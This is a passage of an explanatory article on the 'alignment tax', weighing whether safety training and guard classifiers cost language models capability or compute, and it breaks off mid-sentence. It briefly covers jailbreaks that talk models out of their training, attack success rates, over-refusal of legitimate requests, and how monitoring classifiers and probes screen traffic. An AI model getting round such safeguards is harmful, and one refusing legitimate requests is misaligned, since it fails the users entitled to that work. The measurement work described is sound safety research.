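# Does safety cost a language model compute or capability? The evidence on the alignment tax

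## What the claim says and how a safety cost is measured

An *alignment tax*, sometimes called a *safety tax*, is the extra money, developers' time or computation that an aligned AI system requires, or the ability it loses, compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. "Aligned" has no agreed definition, but a common working one is "helpful, honest and harmless", from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A *negative tax* occurs when alignment training makes a model better at a task, and researchers have measured some of those.

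A common argument is that the alignment tax on language models is large and unavoidable, so a safe model must be slower, more expensive or less capable than an unsafe one. This argument treats several different drawbacks as one, so evidence for one is easily used to support a claim about another. Separating them requires some knowledge of how these models work.

### How a language model is made and served

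A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its *parameters*, also called *weights*, are the numbers that determine what the network computes. Askell and colleagues worked with models that had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The input and output are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, the developer runs a large amount of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting each next token. The Askell models were pretrained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the continuation is often not an answer.

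*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Typically, people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the second network scores highly. The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or handle them with care. It is narrower than *alignment training*, which also covers helpfulness and honesty. A developer who leaves out only the safety training gets a *helpful-only model*, which follows instructions and does not refuse harmful ones.

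*Inference* is running the finished model to produce an answer. The model generates one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the parameters. *Inference compute*, the computation used at this stage, recurs with every answer, whereas training is done once. Post-training normally changes the parameters' values but not their number, so each token takes as much computation after safety training as before. Safety training can therefore raise the computation per answer only by making answers longer.

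The *safety layer* of a deployed system is everything in it meant to prevent harm. Part of it is trained into the model's weights, and the rest runs alongside the model. A *guard classifier* is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. A *probe* is a very small classifier that does a similar job by reading the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a token) instead of the text. When either one flags a request or answer, the system can refuse, or it can use a *fallback*, which means passing the request to a weaker model. Refusing a legitimate request is called *over-refusal*.

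Anthropic uses both a written constitution and a classifier to keep its Claude models from helping to produce biological weapons. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, one of them on giving such help. But users can jailbreak any model, that is, talk it out of its training, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has also run a classifier that blocks bioweapon-related output.

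Training can sometimes replace a safety measure that uses computation every time a model runs. Askell and colleagues improved their models' behaviour by starting every conversation with a prompt of about 4,600 words, which contained fourteen invented exchanges with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once, and it used computation and memory whenever a model ran. They then trained a copy of the model to give, without the prompt, the same probabilities that the original gave with it, so the copy didn't need the extra computation and memory. The copy may have lost a little quality, since human raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

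### The argument in five premises

Few people defend the whole argument in one place. What follows is a reconstruction, and different authors hold up different parts of it:

1. Safety training takes up *capacity* (how much a network of a given size can store and compute) that other skills would use.
2. Safety needs extra computation at every answer.
3. Users therefore get a less capable system.
4. The cost can be cut only by giving up safety or by using smaller models.
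5. The cost is large enough to decide competition between developers.

The premise about capacity is mostly an intuition: a network has only so much room, and lessons about refusing must go somewhere. Its closest published form is a toy model by Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by an independent author. The toy model has a budget of size *N*, each corrected failure uses up two units of it for good, and what remains for capability is the headroom

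*H* = 1 − *B*/*N*,

where *B* is the total burden of corrections so far. If *B* grows faster than *N*, the headroom runs out. That is roughly what the world would look like if the premise were literally true. Canale does not claim that it is, though. The budget is conceptual and does not count parameters, corrections in real training do not lock weights, and Canale's experiments leave untested whether corrections eat into capability at all. So the nearest thing to an advocate of this premise declines to advocate it.

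The evidence for extra computation is firmer. Amodei, while defending the expense, reports that classifiers come to nearly 5% of total inference costs in some models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, describes the alignment tax as a computational and temporal burden and credits the point to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. But the burden it describes is on the speed of *development*, rather than on the computation needed for every answer. Safety checks add computation to every answer only if they read all the traffic, and safety built into the model's weights does not necessarily add any.

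Askell and colleagues stated the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones in order to test it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes much further, defining a safety tax as the general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice". This seems like a poor way to define something one hopes to measure, because it rules out a result of zero in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, reviews several kinds of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss must occur.

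Even if the classifiers take 5% of the inference bill, users get a less capable system only if the developer has a fixed budget per answer and pays for the classifiers by spending less on the main model. The developer could instead charge more or earn less. Amodei says the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, which means Anthropic pays some of the cost itself.

The best-known argument that the cost of safety cannot be cut safely predates today's chatbots. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about computer security by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one character hopes that careful engineering might turn out faster than careless engineering. The other replies that, if everyone has the same tools, any unusually fast way of being careful can be degraded into an even faster way of being careless. Yudkowsky plainly meant the lesson to apply beyond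 software. Steven Byrnes made a related claim in the title of a 2021 post, "Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI". The reading list on LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page includes that post alongside "Against ubiquitous alignment taxes" and "The case for a negative alignment tax", so the community that coined the phrase never agreed on whether the tradeoff is inevitable.

Yudkowsky's argument is not enough to establish the premise. Even if all of it is correct, it shows only that a careful project never takes fewer resources than a careless one *with the same tools*. It doesn't establish how large the difference is, so it is consistent with an alignment tax that falls from 50% to 1%.

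The half of the premise about smaller models is purely a reconstruction, and none of these authors argues for it. The reasoning would be that if computation per answer is fixed and the checks use some of it, the main model has to be smaller. That is coherent, but it assumes the same fixed budget as the "therefore" above.

People most often defend the argument by pointing to competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asked whether aligned systems could compete with unaligned ones whose makers cut ethical corners. He thought the danger depended on how intense the competition was and how much those makers gained by cutting corners. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies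 drop their classifiers to save money.

### How the term changed its meaning

Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term dates the published talk to April 2020 and lists a February 2017 article in which Yudkowsky argued that alignment adds significant development time.

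Yudkowsky measured the cost of safety in time. In his security dialogue from November 2017, he estimated that a careful project in new territory should expect to take two years longer than an incautious one, or 50% longer, whichever is less. The dialogue's expert calls this a very optimistic lower bound. The estimate compares two whole projects with identical people, insights and resources, working on a system of a kind nobody had yet built.

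Christiano broadened the idea. In the passage that Wiktionary quotes, the tax is what one gives up by insisting on alignment when there is a tension between an AI robustly trying to do what its user wants and being competent. He distinguished getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, from reducing it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align.

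Askell and colleagues made the tax measurable by running the same test on the same model with and without the long prompt and comparing the scores. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A few months later, in March 2022, OpenAI researchers published their paper on InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. They wanted a procedure without a tax because, they wrote, the tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

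Within about five years, "alignment tax" had gone from meaning years of delay in a hypothetical project to meaning percentage points on a benchmark. Both uses are legitimate, but they refer to different things, so it is a mistake to take the scale of the tax from the earlier use and the evidence for it from the later one.

### Performance, development and time to deployment

Leike's essay, which readers were discussing by January 2023, sorts safety costs into three kinds. This division is similar to Kokotajlo's earlier distinction between systems that compete on performance, cost and date.

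A model has a *performance tax* on a capability if its aligned version performs at a lower level, *Z′*, than its unaligned version, *Z*. The tax is specific to each capability, since an aligned model can be worse at translation but better at programming.

A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment work, including researchers, human labellers, computation and software. By Leike's own rough estimate, InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. Aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort, so the tax should fall as a share of development cost as models grow. He adds that, in practice, companies probably spend more on aligning expensive models because more is at stake.

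A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release. The steps are collecting prompts and demonstrations, training on them, collecting comparisons, training the reward model, reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. They happen one after another, and most need some debugging. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse enough data and code to get a pretty good model in three months. He warned against assuming that this time would keep falling, because more capable models will at some point need alignment techniques whose infrastructure does not yet exist.

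Only the performance tax refers to a weaker model. A developer can spend heavily on labellers and lose six months, yet the finished model may be just as capable. Safety checks that run outside the model don't fit the scheme well. A guard classifier costs money to develop, but its main expense is running on every request, which is neither a delay nor a lower score. Kokotajlo's idea of cost-competitiveness covers this expense because it includes the cost of operating a system as well as building it.

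### Compared with what?

Each of these costs is a difference between a system and a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the result is a loss or a gain. Researchers use at least four baselines.

The *base model* is the usual one in technical papers. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

Δ = Φ(pretrained model) − Φ(safety-trained model),

where Φ is the score on a suite of general tests, so that a positive number means a loss. This is easy to compute. The trouble is that it charges everything that happened in post-training to safety, including the training in helpfulness. It also depends heavily on what Φ measures. InstructGPT lost ground to GPT-3 on some benchmarks for question answering and translation, and mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning recovered most but not all of it. Yet Leike reports that people comparing answers to real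 prompts preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. That is a tax on one measure and a large negative tax on the other, against the same baseline.

Comparing a safety-trained model with a *helpful-only model* isolates the safety cost that most people have in mind. Both models have been trained to be useful assistants, but the helpful-only model refuses nothing. Developers have good reason not to release such a model, so outsiders can seldom run the comparison.

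One baseline is *the same model without its outer checks*, which has the same weights. Amodei's figure of nearly 5% is for this kind of comparison. The checks don't change the answer to any request they let through, so their whole cost is computation, possible delay and blocked requests.

Customers compare a model with *a rival's less guarded model*. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. Yudkowsky's comparison of two projects with identical resources is an idealised version of this baseline, without those other differences.

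To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a released model scores 68 on a test, while its base model scores 60, its helpful-only version 70 and a rival's model 71. Suppose also that the outer checks use 5% of inference compute and block nothing on the test.

| Baseline | Apparent tax on the released model |
|---|---|
| Base model | −8 points (a gain) |
| Helpful-only model | 2 points |
| Same model without outer checks | 0 points, about 5% more computation |
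| Rival's less guarded model | 3 points, cause unknown |

The gain of 8 points over the base model combines a gain of 10 from helpfulness training and a loss of 2 from safety training. It would therefore be a mistake to report the 8 points as proof that safety training doesn't reduce capability, or to attribute all 3 points of the rival's lead to safety. The table also shows how a negative tax can be consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. If some part of alignment training makes models better, a careless competitor will copy that part and skip the rest. The tax may then be negative when measured against the base model but still slightly positive when measured against the competitor.

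The comparison must also hold fixed how safe the aligned model is. Canale defines the capability cost as the capability lost in bringing a model to a stated safety target, meaning a particular evaluation and a tolerated failure rate on it. Without such a target, training that does little to make a model safer will appear to have a low capability cost.

### Turning lost points into computation

A two-point drop on a benchmark means little to anyone paying for a model. Leike proposed a more natural unit, extra inference compute. If the aligned model needs *T*% more inference compute to raise its score from *Z′* back to *Z*, its *compute-equivalent tax* is *T*%.

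His examples use a method called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs two tries to match what the unaligned model does in one, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four tries on a tenth of its tasks and a single try on the rest, the total is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

times the original computation, and the tax is 30%. Leike wrote 40%. He had multiplied four tries by 10%, and a reader pointed out that this counts an answer the model would have had to produce anyway. In general, best-of-*n* on a fraction *f* of tasks costs an extra *f* × (*n* − 1).

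The measure leaves out the work of picking the best of the *n* answers. The tax is also undefined where extra tries do not help. A model that reliably refuses a legitimate request will probably refuse it four times, and no amount of inference compute will restore *Z*. Over-refusal therefore needs to be counted separately.

The safety checks themselves raise a smaller bookkeeping problem, because people quote their cost in two ways. *Overhead* is safety compute divided by all other compute. *Share* is safety compute divided by the total. Set the total to 1 and call the share *s*; everything else is then 1 − *s*, and

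overhead = share / (1 − share).

A 20% share is the same as a 25% overhead, so a vendor and a critic can quote different figures for one system and both be right. Amodei's "close to 5%" is a share, since he gives it as a part of total inference costs. If costs track computation, it corresponds to an overhead of about 5.3%, so the distinction hardly matters. It matters much more for the model that always needs two tries, where the overhead is 100% and the share is 50%.

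## Does safety training use up room in the network?

If safety training uses up capacity, the model might need more computation per token, or it might have less room for everything else. The question about computation can be answered from the arithmetic of neural networks.

### The cost of a token

Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations. Passing an input through a table with *N* rows and *N* columns takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the table's *N*² weights. A *dense* model uses all its weights for every token, so one with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations per token. This count leaves out attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, which can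 add a lot of computation when the text is long.

The compute needed to generate a token doesn't depend on what the model's weights encode. Multiplying by 0.31 takes as long as multiplying by 0.29, whether the weight helps the model name the capital of Peru or decline a request for nerve gas. Safety training can therefore increase the compute an answer takes only by making the answer longer. The same is true of *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, because the designers fix the number of sub-networks per token in advance.

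### Bits per parameter

Storage is harder to measure, because nobody knows how much information a collection of web pages contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They drew nearly all of these details at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate how many bits the facts contained. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.) They then trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people and used how accurately each model had learned the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

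Models of different sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Later estimates vary. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise. They found about 3.6 bits per parameter, in networks of at most 7 million parameters. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. A similar experiment on a different family of networks, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*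 (2026) summarises the two better-known results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. The constant evidently depends on the set-up, and applying it to a commercial model means extrapolating a long way. However, an error of a factor of five does not matter much for the present question.

A model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 140 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. If the developer wanted it to memorize a 30,000-word rulebook, at about six characters per word and 8 bits per character, the text would take up roughly 1.4 million bits, or 0.001% of that capacity. A rulebook a thousand times as long would take up 1%, or just under 3% if the model could hold only 0.7 bits per parameter.

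These figures overstate the space the rulebook needs, because they count every letter in full, while a trained model finds English very predictable. Thinking Machines estimates that the text language models train on usually carries about 1 bit of information per token, which would reduce the rulebook to about 40,000 bits.

If safety training ever ran into a storage limit, it would be in small models. A model with 1 billion parameters can store about 2 billion bits, so the original rulebook would take up 0.07% of its capacity, and a version a thousand times larger would take up 70%.

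The network is probably already full before safety training begins. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 1 bit per token, memorising all that text would take up to 15 trillion bits, which is at least 500 times what the network can hold by either of the better-known estimates. Anything the model learns afterwards may have to displace something. But safety training would displace only as much as it takes up itself, which is 0.001% of the network's capacity.

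Allen-Zhu and Li also found that junk text can crowd out useful knowledge. They mixed useful biographies with worthless ones, at seven junk tokens for each useful token. When each useful fact was presented 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. With 1,000 presentations the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3, which suggests that most of it came from too little training on the useful facts, not from a lack of space. Safety examples also make up far less than seven-eighths of a model's training data, the share that was junk in this experiment. Thinking Machines describes pretraining as using tens of trillions of tokens, and the datasets used afterwards as gigabits or megabits in size.

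### Conduct is not a list of facts

The rulebook calculation has an obvious weakness, which is that it covers only memorising the rules. A model could recite all 30,000 words and still explain how to make a poison to someone who presented the question as chemistry homework. To behave well, a model must recognise a harmful request in any language or disguise and respond sensibly. The 2-bit figure comes from invented facts of the form "this person, birthday, 2 October 1996", so it doesn't measure how much room those abilities need.

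A better measure would give the size of a skill. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. Given a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of a task *T* at performance level δ as

*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on *T*.

The program's length includes everything in it, such as a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a list of changes to the weights, but not what the model already has in θ. If a short program is enough for the model to do a task well, the model already contained most of what the task requires.

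No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones, which give an upper limit on its length. They used three open models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, a program of 1.2 million bits, about 151 kilobytes, was enough for strong performance. The rulebook is close to the same size, which suggests that teaching a pretrained model a way of behaving need not take much more information than writing the instructions down, because the model already has the concepts that the instructions refer to.

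That evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, not safety. Base models could also need much longer programs, of megabytes or even gigabytes, to reach the best scores the researchers obtained. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, more than half of what a 7-billion-parameter model holds at 2 bits per parameter. The gigabyte figure is an upper limit, and a gigabyte of weight changes can contain much less than a gigabyte of information, but some skills may still take up a lot of room in the network.

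### How much post-training changes

Another approach is to ask how much information safety training could add. Reinforcement learning adds little, because the model receives a single score for a complete answer, perhaps thousands of tokens long. If the score only records whether the answer was good or bad, it carries at most 1 bit.

Thinking Machines gives a more careful version for policy-gradient methods, the standard kind. Each update to the weights has the form

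update = (a direction computed from the model's own answer) × (how much better than average the answer scored).

The direction depends on the answer and the current weights, so any new information about what the trainer wants must come from the second factor. If that factor can take *k* different values, it carries at most log₂ *k* bits. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At 1 bit per attempt, the whole run supplied at most about 320,000 bits.

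The company tested the idea with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. This method freezes each table of weights and trains a correction to it, formed by multiplying two much thinner tables. The width of the thin tables, called the *rank*, limits how complicated the correction can be. The developer can then add the correction into the original table without increasing the table's size or the compute needed to run the model. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the corrections for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contain about 3 million numbers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, training only these numbers reached the same peak performance as training all 8 billion parameters.

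Supervised training, in which the model imitates written examples, supplies far more information, up to about 1 bit per token. But 10,000 safety examples of 200 tokens each would still contain at most about 2 million bits. By this measure too, a modest course of safety training contains about as much information as the rulebook.

This doesn't limit how far training moves the weights. A run that supplies 320,000 useful bits can still change billions of weights, partly at random, so researchers have also compared the weights before and after training.

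Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. Developers had trained several of these models on people's preferences between answers, which was the method closest to alignment training among those studied. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left only 6 to 15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical models that did as well or slightly better on tests.

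*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many of the weights that looked unchanged after reinforcement learning had received updates too small to record. The share of weights that visibly changed, between 4% and 31.5%, therefore doesn't measure how much of the network the training used. These models store each weight in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that a single change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in rounding. When Zhu and colleagues made the training steps larger, most of the apparent sparsity went away.

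In a test designed for the 16-bit format, reinforcement learning still left more of the stored weights unchanged than supervised training did (36 to 92%, against 0.6 to 18.8%). *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged proportion falls as reinforcement learning continues.

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much room training uses. A weight that moves by 1% still does nearly what it did before, so if supervised training slightly alters 99% of the weights, it hasn't used up 99% of the network. Nothing in these measurements corresponds to the shrinking budget in Canale's toy model.

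Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about safety itself in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. They trained models on 11,532 examples of safe responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful ones, plus some ordinary instruction data. They used LoRA at rank 16, starting from directions inside the network that distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. For Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, the weights LoRA added amounted to 0.19% of the parameter count, and the share of responses that a judging model rated safe rose from 57.6% to 99.6%.

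If those 17 million numbers store 2 bits each, everything the model learned about safety fit into about 34 million bits, or 0.19% of its storage. That is more than the rulebook takes up, but still very little. Resisting determined attackers may take more storage, since an automated attack still succeeded 13.1% of the time.

### Interference between skills

In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues also trained the full set of weights on safety data, which reduced general ability more than the small corrections did. On tests of general ability scored from 0 to 1, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.313 after full training and 0.404 with the small corrections. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.339 and 0.670, respectively. Storage cannot explain these differences. Both methods taught similar behavior to a network of the same size, so if the damage came from taking up room,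 it should have been similar too.

A defender of the premise can therefore drop the claim about storage and make the much better argument that safety training interferes with other skills.

Each layer of the network represents its input as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Much research on how language models work internally assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. "This request is dangerous" might be one direction and "this is organic chemistry" another. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, some of the directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*.

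Overlap means that training cannot always change one thing at a time. Suppose safety training shifts the network's internal numbers by one unit along the safety direction. A skill whose direction is at right angles to the safety direction is unaffected. At 80°, the shift also moves the numbers 0.17 units along the skill's direction, and at 60° it moves them 0.5 units. This shift uses no storage, so a network with plenty of spare room could still get worse at chemistry when it learned to refuse requests for poisons.

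Wang and colleagues think ordinary LoRA is weak in safety training because of this kind of entanglement. They used sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping concepts. These are auxiliary networks that convert the model's internal numbers into a longer list in which each entry ideally stands for one concept. Starting the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's training from directions found this way, instead of random ones, raised its safety rate from 92.4% to 99.6% and its ability score from 0.350 to 0.404.

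We would expect that result if entanglement were the problem, but it doesn't measure entanglement. Their proof compares two ways of finding the safety directions, assuming that the autoencoder separates concepts well. It doesn't establish that safety and general ability overlap. The weakness they set out to explain is also fairly small in their own results, where ordinary LoRA came within two percentage points of full training on the main safety test for all three models.

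### The tax as an angle

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of interference. Let *v* be the safety direction and *c* the direction in which a particular capability improves, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. Alignment training shifts the network's internal numbers by a vector δ. The safety gain is the part of δ that lies along *v*, and the capability change is the part that lies along *c*. The length of δ is at most *B*, a limit that represents the penalty trainers commonly impose on moving too far from the original model.

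Young defines the *tax rate* τ as the squared length of the part of *v* that lies within the space of capability directions. For a single capability this is

τ = cos² α.

If the trainer insists on leaving capability exactly where it was, the largest possible safety gain is

*B* √(1 − τ).

With an angle of 60°, τ is 0.25, and the trainer can still get 87% of the maximum safety gain at no cost in capability. A tax rate of 25% is thus milder than it sounds. The price appears as 13% less safety, and the trainer can avoid even that by accepting some change in capability. The complete tradeoff between a safety gain Δ<sub>S</sub> and a capability change Δ<sub>C</sub> is a section of an ellipse:

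Δ<sub>S</sub> = Δ<sub>C</sub> cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ<sub>C</sub>²).

There is a problem with the sign. Young describes an angle of 0° as the worst case, in which any gain in safety costs nearly as much capability. But putting α = 0 into the equation gives Δ<sub>S</sub> = Δ<sub>C</sub>, so that safety and capability rise *together*. The bad case is 180°, where the two directions are opposite. Squaring the cosine hides the difference:

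| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Best safety gain with capability fixed | Capability change from the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +*B* |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 *B* | +0.50 *B* |
| 90° | 0 | *B* | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 *B* | −0.50 *B* |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −*B* |

τ measures how much safety and a capability overlap. The overlap may be a tax or a benefit, so a high τ alone is not evidence of a tax. Young derives a condition for a negative tax elsewhere in the paper, and the mathematics is sound if the reader keeps track of the sign.

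The theory's most interesting claim is that τ has two components:

τ = τ₀ + *R*(*d*),

where *d* is the number of dimensions. The *irreducible* part, τ₀, comes from real connections between tasks. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does, and advanced chemistry, which includes knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. A larger network would not separate these, because the overlap is in the subject matter.

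The other part, *R*(*d*), is the *packing residual*, which arises because unrelated concepts have to share a limited number of dimensions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*d*, so *m* unrelated capabilities contribute about *m*/*d* to the tax rate. For 100 capabilities in 4,096 dimensions this is 2.4%, and doubling the dimensions halves it. This part of the theory is closest to the original intuition about limited room. Under the theory, the shortage should ease as networks grow, unless the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

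Young makes four predictions and tests none of them in the paper:

- Angles measured before alignment training should show which tasks will lose the most.
- In wider networks, the tax on arithmetic and translation should fall towards zero, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry should level off.
- Blending a model's weights from before and after alignment, in different proportions at each layer, should beat a uniform blend most clearly when the angles differ between layers.
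- If two safety goals pull a capability in opposite directions, holding that capability fixed should make it easier to achieve both.

Young shows that several earlier results fit the theory, including the finding that safety training harms reasoning more than other skills. Young reasonably does not count these results as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable amount of tradeoff would fit them. Mathematics is an example of this flexibility, since Young attributes past losses on it to overlap with safety yet expects arithmetic to have no lasting overlap. Both could be true if the overlap comes from packing, but only measurements on networks of several sizes could confirm that.

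The prediction about angles would be the easiest to check. As written, it makes a task's loss proportional to τ, so it would predict a loss at 60°, where the geometry gives a gain. A fair test would use the cosine itself. It would also have to allow for Young's assumptions that concepts are straight directions, that the shift is small, and that one average shift can stand for the different effects that training has on different inputs. Because of the last assumption, the theory can't support conclusions about adversarial attacks, where Young expects the tax to be higher.

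Even without such a test, the two versions of the premise predict different patterns of damage. If the problem is a shortage of storage, safety training should weaken all of a model's skills slightly, with the largest effect in small models. If the problem is interference, it should leave many skills untouched, harm those that share directions with safety, and perhaps improve a few.

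## Computation spent on safety while the model answers

Safety training doesn't change how much computation a model uses per token. If safety still needs extra computation for every answer, as the argument's second premise holds, then either a separate program reads what passes between the user and the model, or the model itself reads and writes more tokens. Developers have published figures for several separate programs, which range from almost no computation to about a quarter of what the main model uses.

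### What makes a guard expensive

A guard classifier is usually a smaller language model. Like the main model, it performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads. If the guard has *g* parameters and reads *r* tokens, while the main model has *m* parameters and processes *t* tokens, then

overhead ≈ (*g* / *m*) × (*r* / *t*).

If the main model has 100 billion parameters and the guard has 10 billion, a guard that reads every token once adds 10% to the computation. If it reads only the users' requests, and these make up a fifth of the tokens, it adds 2%. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads 55 messages' worth of text over a ten-message conversation and adds 55%.

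The formula is rough because it leaves out attention and treats reading a token as equivalent to writing one. For a mixture-of-experts model, *m* should also count only the parameters that each token uses. Hardware can read a text faster than it can write one of the same length, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to generate new tokens one at a time. A guard that reads a lot and returns only a verdict may therefore take less hardware time than an estimate from the formula.

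A tiny guard saves compute, but it may fail to understand a request that the main model understands. A guard as capable as the main model avoids this problem, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that running one on every interaction could double the cost. If guards had to keep pace with the models they watch, *g*/*m* would stay close to 1, and the guard's share of the compute would not shrink as main models got bigger.

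*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first published system for screening requests and answers, which uses a separate classifier for each. Anthropic wrote a list of principles about which content to allow. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not. Claude then generated examples of allowed and prohibited content in several languages and styles, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computation. The improved version increased the computation needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

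The 23.7% figure supports the premise, but the refusal figure is much weaker evidence. It comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so an increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant.

### The two-stage design

In January 2026 Anthropic announced a successor that uses far less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the intermediate designs that led to it, each of which isolates a different source of the added computation.

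They first replaced the two guards with a single *exchange classifier*, which evaluates an answer together with the request that prompted it. The new system was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute. The old pair had used a model the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, to check requests and a smaller one to check answers. The new system used a Haiku-sized model for both, and the larger size accounts for the extra compute, as the formula would predict.

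Next they put a cheaper classifier in front. In this arrangement, called a *cascade*, the cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The cost is

overhead = *p* + *f* × *c*,

where *p* is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, *f* is the fraction it passes on, and *c* is what the large classifier would cost if it read everything. Their first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total came to

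*c*/3 + 0.1*c* ≈ 0.43*c*.

The small classifier, which was meant to reduce computation, accounted for about 77% of that total, so making the large classifier more efficient would have helped very little.

So they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. The finished system works like this:

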